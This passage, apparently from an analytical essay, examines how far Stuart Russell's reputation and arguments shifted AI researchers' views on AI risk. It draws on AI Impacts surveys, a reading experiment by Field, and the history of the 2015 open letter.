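| Mid-2016 to mid-2022 | CHAI, *Human Compatible*, the new textbook, the first large language models | 58% | 60% |
| Mid-2022 to October 2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Hinton's and Bengio's warnings | 54% | 70% |

By the time of the first survey, Bostrom, Hawking, Musk and Russell had all made their case, and most machine-learning authors still thought other problems were more worth their time. No earlier survey exists for comparison, so the surveys can't show how much opinion had already moved. They do show that much of the change came later, when the four men's arguments were no longer new.

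The largest rise in perceived importance came between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT doesn't explain the rest. The surveyed researchers' forecast for human-level AI also hardly moved in that period. In 2016 they gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, and in 2022 by 2060. Over the next fourteen months the forecast moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and Hinton and Bengio issued their warnings, but the share who thought Russell's problem very important did not rise.

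After ChatGPT, only the value people saw in working on the problem today went up. That makes sense because a nearer date is a good reason to start sooner, even though the wrong objective is the same problem whether the machine arrives in 2060 or 2047.

Russell was most productive as a campaigner from 2016 to 2022. But in June 2016, as the first survey was closing, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other researchers, mostly at Google and OpenAI, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper described the dangers of badly chosen objectives as practical problems for people who train neural networks. The leading companies then built their own safety teams. A young machine-learning researcher in 2022 could easily have come to respect the subject through them without ever opening Russell's book.

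Much of the shift may also come from newcomers who entered the field when safety was already an established topic, rather than from sceptics who changed their minds. Machine learning grew so fast in these years that the later surveys reached largely different people. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their main area of AI for only five years, so most would not have been working in it at the time of the first survey. In 2022 AI Impacts also contacted people who had taken the earlier surveys, which is the right way to distinguish between these explanations, but its report on that round gives no separate results for them.

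If newcomers account for most of the change, the influence that matters is slow and comes through textbooks, courses and the problems supervisors suggest. Russell had more of this influence than Musk or Hawking, but he may have had less than the companies where many of these newcomers hoped to work.

### Was it his name or his argument?

No study has shown AI researchers the same argument under different names. The AI Impacts surveys can't separate the effect of Russell's name from that of the argument itself, because every round presented the argument as Stuart Russell's summary, so everyone who judged it also saw his name. Some would have known the name from their textbook, though others may not have recognised it.

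Grace's team could easily have tested whether Russell's name affected the answers in 2023 by leaving it off half the questionnaires. With 1,322 answers, the team could have detected a difference of about eight percentage points between the two groups. A third version could have named Hinton or an unknown graduate student.

Field's survey comes closest to such an experiment. He randomly gave each participant one of four texts. The first was an extract from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine". The second was from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that warns about several technologies. The third was from "Situational Awareness", a vivid forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated nine statements about AI risk before and after reading,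 and said how plausible and convincing they found the text.

Participants rated Russell's extract most favourably, but neither it nor the other texts changed their beliefs much. There was a slight trend towards more concern, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports no significant effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so Field could reliably have detected only differences of around a full point on the five-point scale. Because each author wrote a different text, Russell's higher rating could reflect his name, his calmer tone or a better argument.

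In 2022 Vael Gates, who later appeared among CHAI's alumni, interviewed about 100 AI researchers on risk. Field cites the finding that they preferred material aimed at a machine-learning audience, which tends to be more technical, less philosophical and written by machine-learning researchers. This again doesn't separate the effect of the author from that of the style, but it suggests that researchers care whether a writer is one of their own.

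Omohundro and Yudkowsky had made much the same argument years before Russell did, and no president of AAAI signed anything as a result. When Russell helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference and drafted the letter, the presidents of AAAI and IJCAI signed within days. His reputation across the field, which Open Philanthropy also noted, surely helped. But the letter was also far milder than anything Yudkowsky had written, and deep learning had made progress harder to ignore, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to Russell's standing.

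Russell's long-serving colleagues, who know his early work best, are slightly less concerned than researchers overall. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 58% of all participants gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 48% of those who had spent twenty years or more in their current field. One might expect the opposite if Russell's standing had been decisive. But this isn't strong evidence against his influence, because people who have seen several waves of excitement about AI collapse have good reason to doubt the next one.

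### An outsider to deep learning

Russell's standing came from his work on rationality and probability and from his textbook, while the field was moving towards neural networks. Neural network researchers, whom he most needed to persuade, therefore had the least professional reason to defer to him.

His argument also describes a machine as his own research does, as something that maximises a utility function. Many people who work on language models don't recognise their systems in that description. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert answered that "LLMs are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". That answer is less convincing now that companies sell language models as agents, but it shows why someone might find Russell's reasoning valid and still think it didn't apply to language models.

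The surveys suggest that this distance did less damage than one might expect. Russell's community publishes more at AAAI and IJCAI, which Grace's team added to its survey in 2023. Where the team checked, researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML held very similar opinions to the whole group. The comparison is weak because deep learning had spread to all these conferences by then, but there is no sign that only his old colleagues considered Russell's concern respectable.

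The distance probably hurt him more when it came to his solution. Machine-learning researchers came to accept that aligning a machine with human values is an important and difficult problem, but they worked on it with their own methods, mostly human feedback, instead of building assistance games. They could do this without accepting Russell's view that the whole field had the wrong foundations, and few seem to have accepted it.

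By 2023 researchers also had warnings from people with well-established authority in deep learning. When Bengio, Hinton and 23 others published "Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress" in *Science* in 2024, Russell was the 22nd author. The order of names reflects who was now leading the appeal, though it isn't a ranking of influence.

Russell's standing therefore probably mattered most around 2015, when researchers who had private doubts or an interest in the subject needed a respected colleague to speak up first. It is hard to imagine the presidents of AAAI and IJCAI signing a letter in January 2015 if Yudkowsky had drafted it. Hinton and Bengio would probably have spoken out in 2023 without Russell, because their reasons came from what the machines could do.
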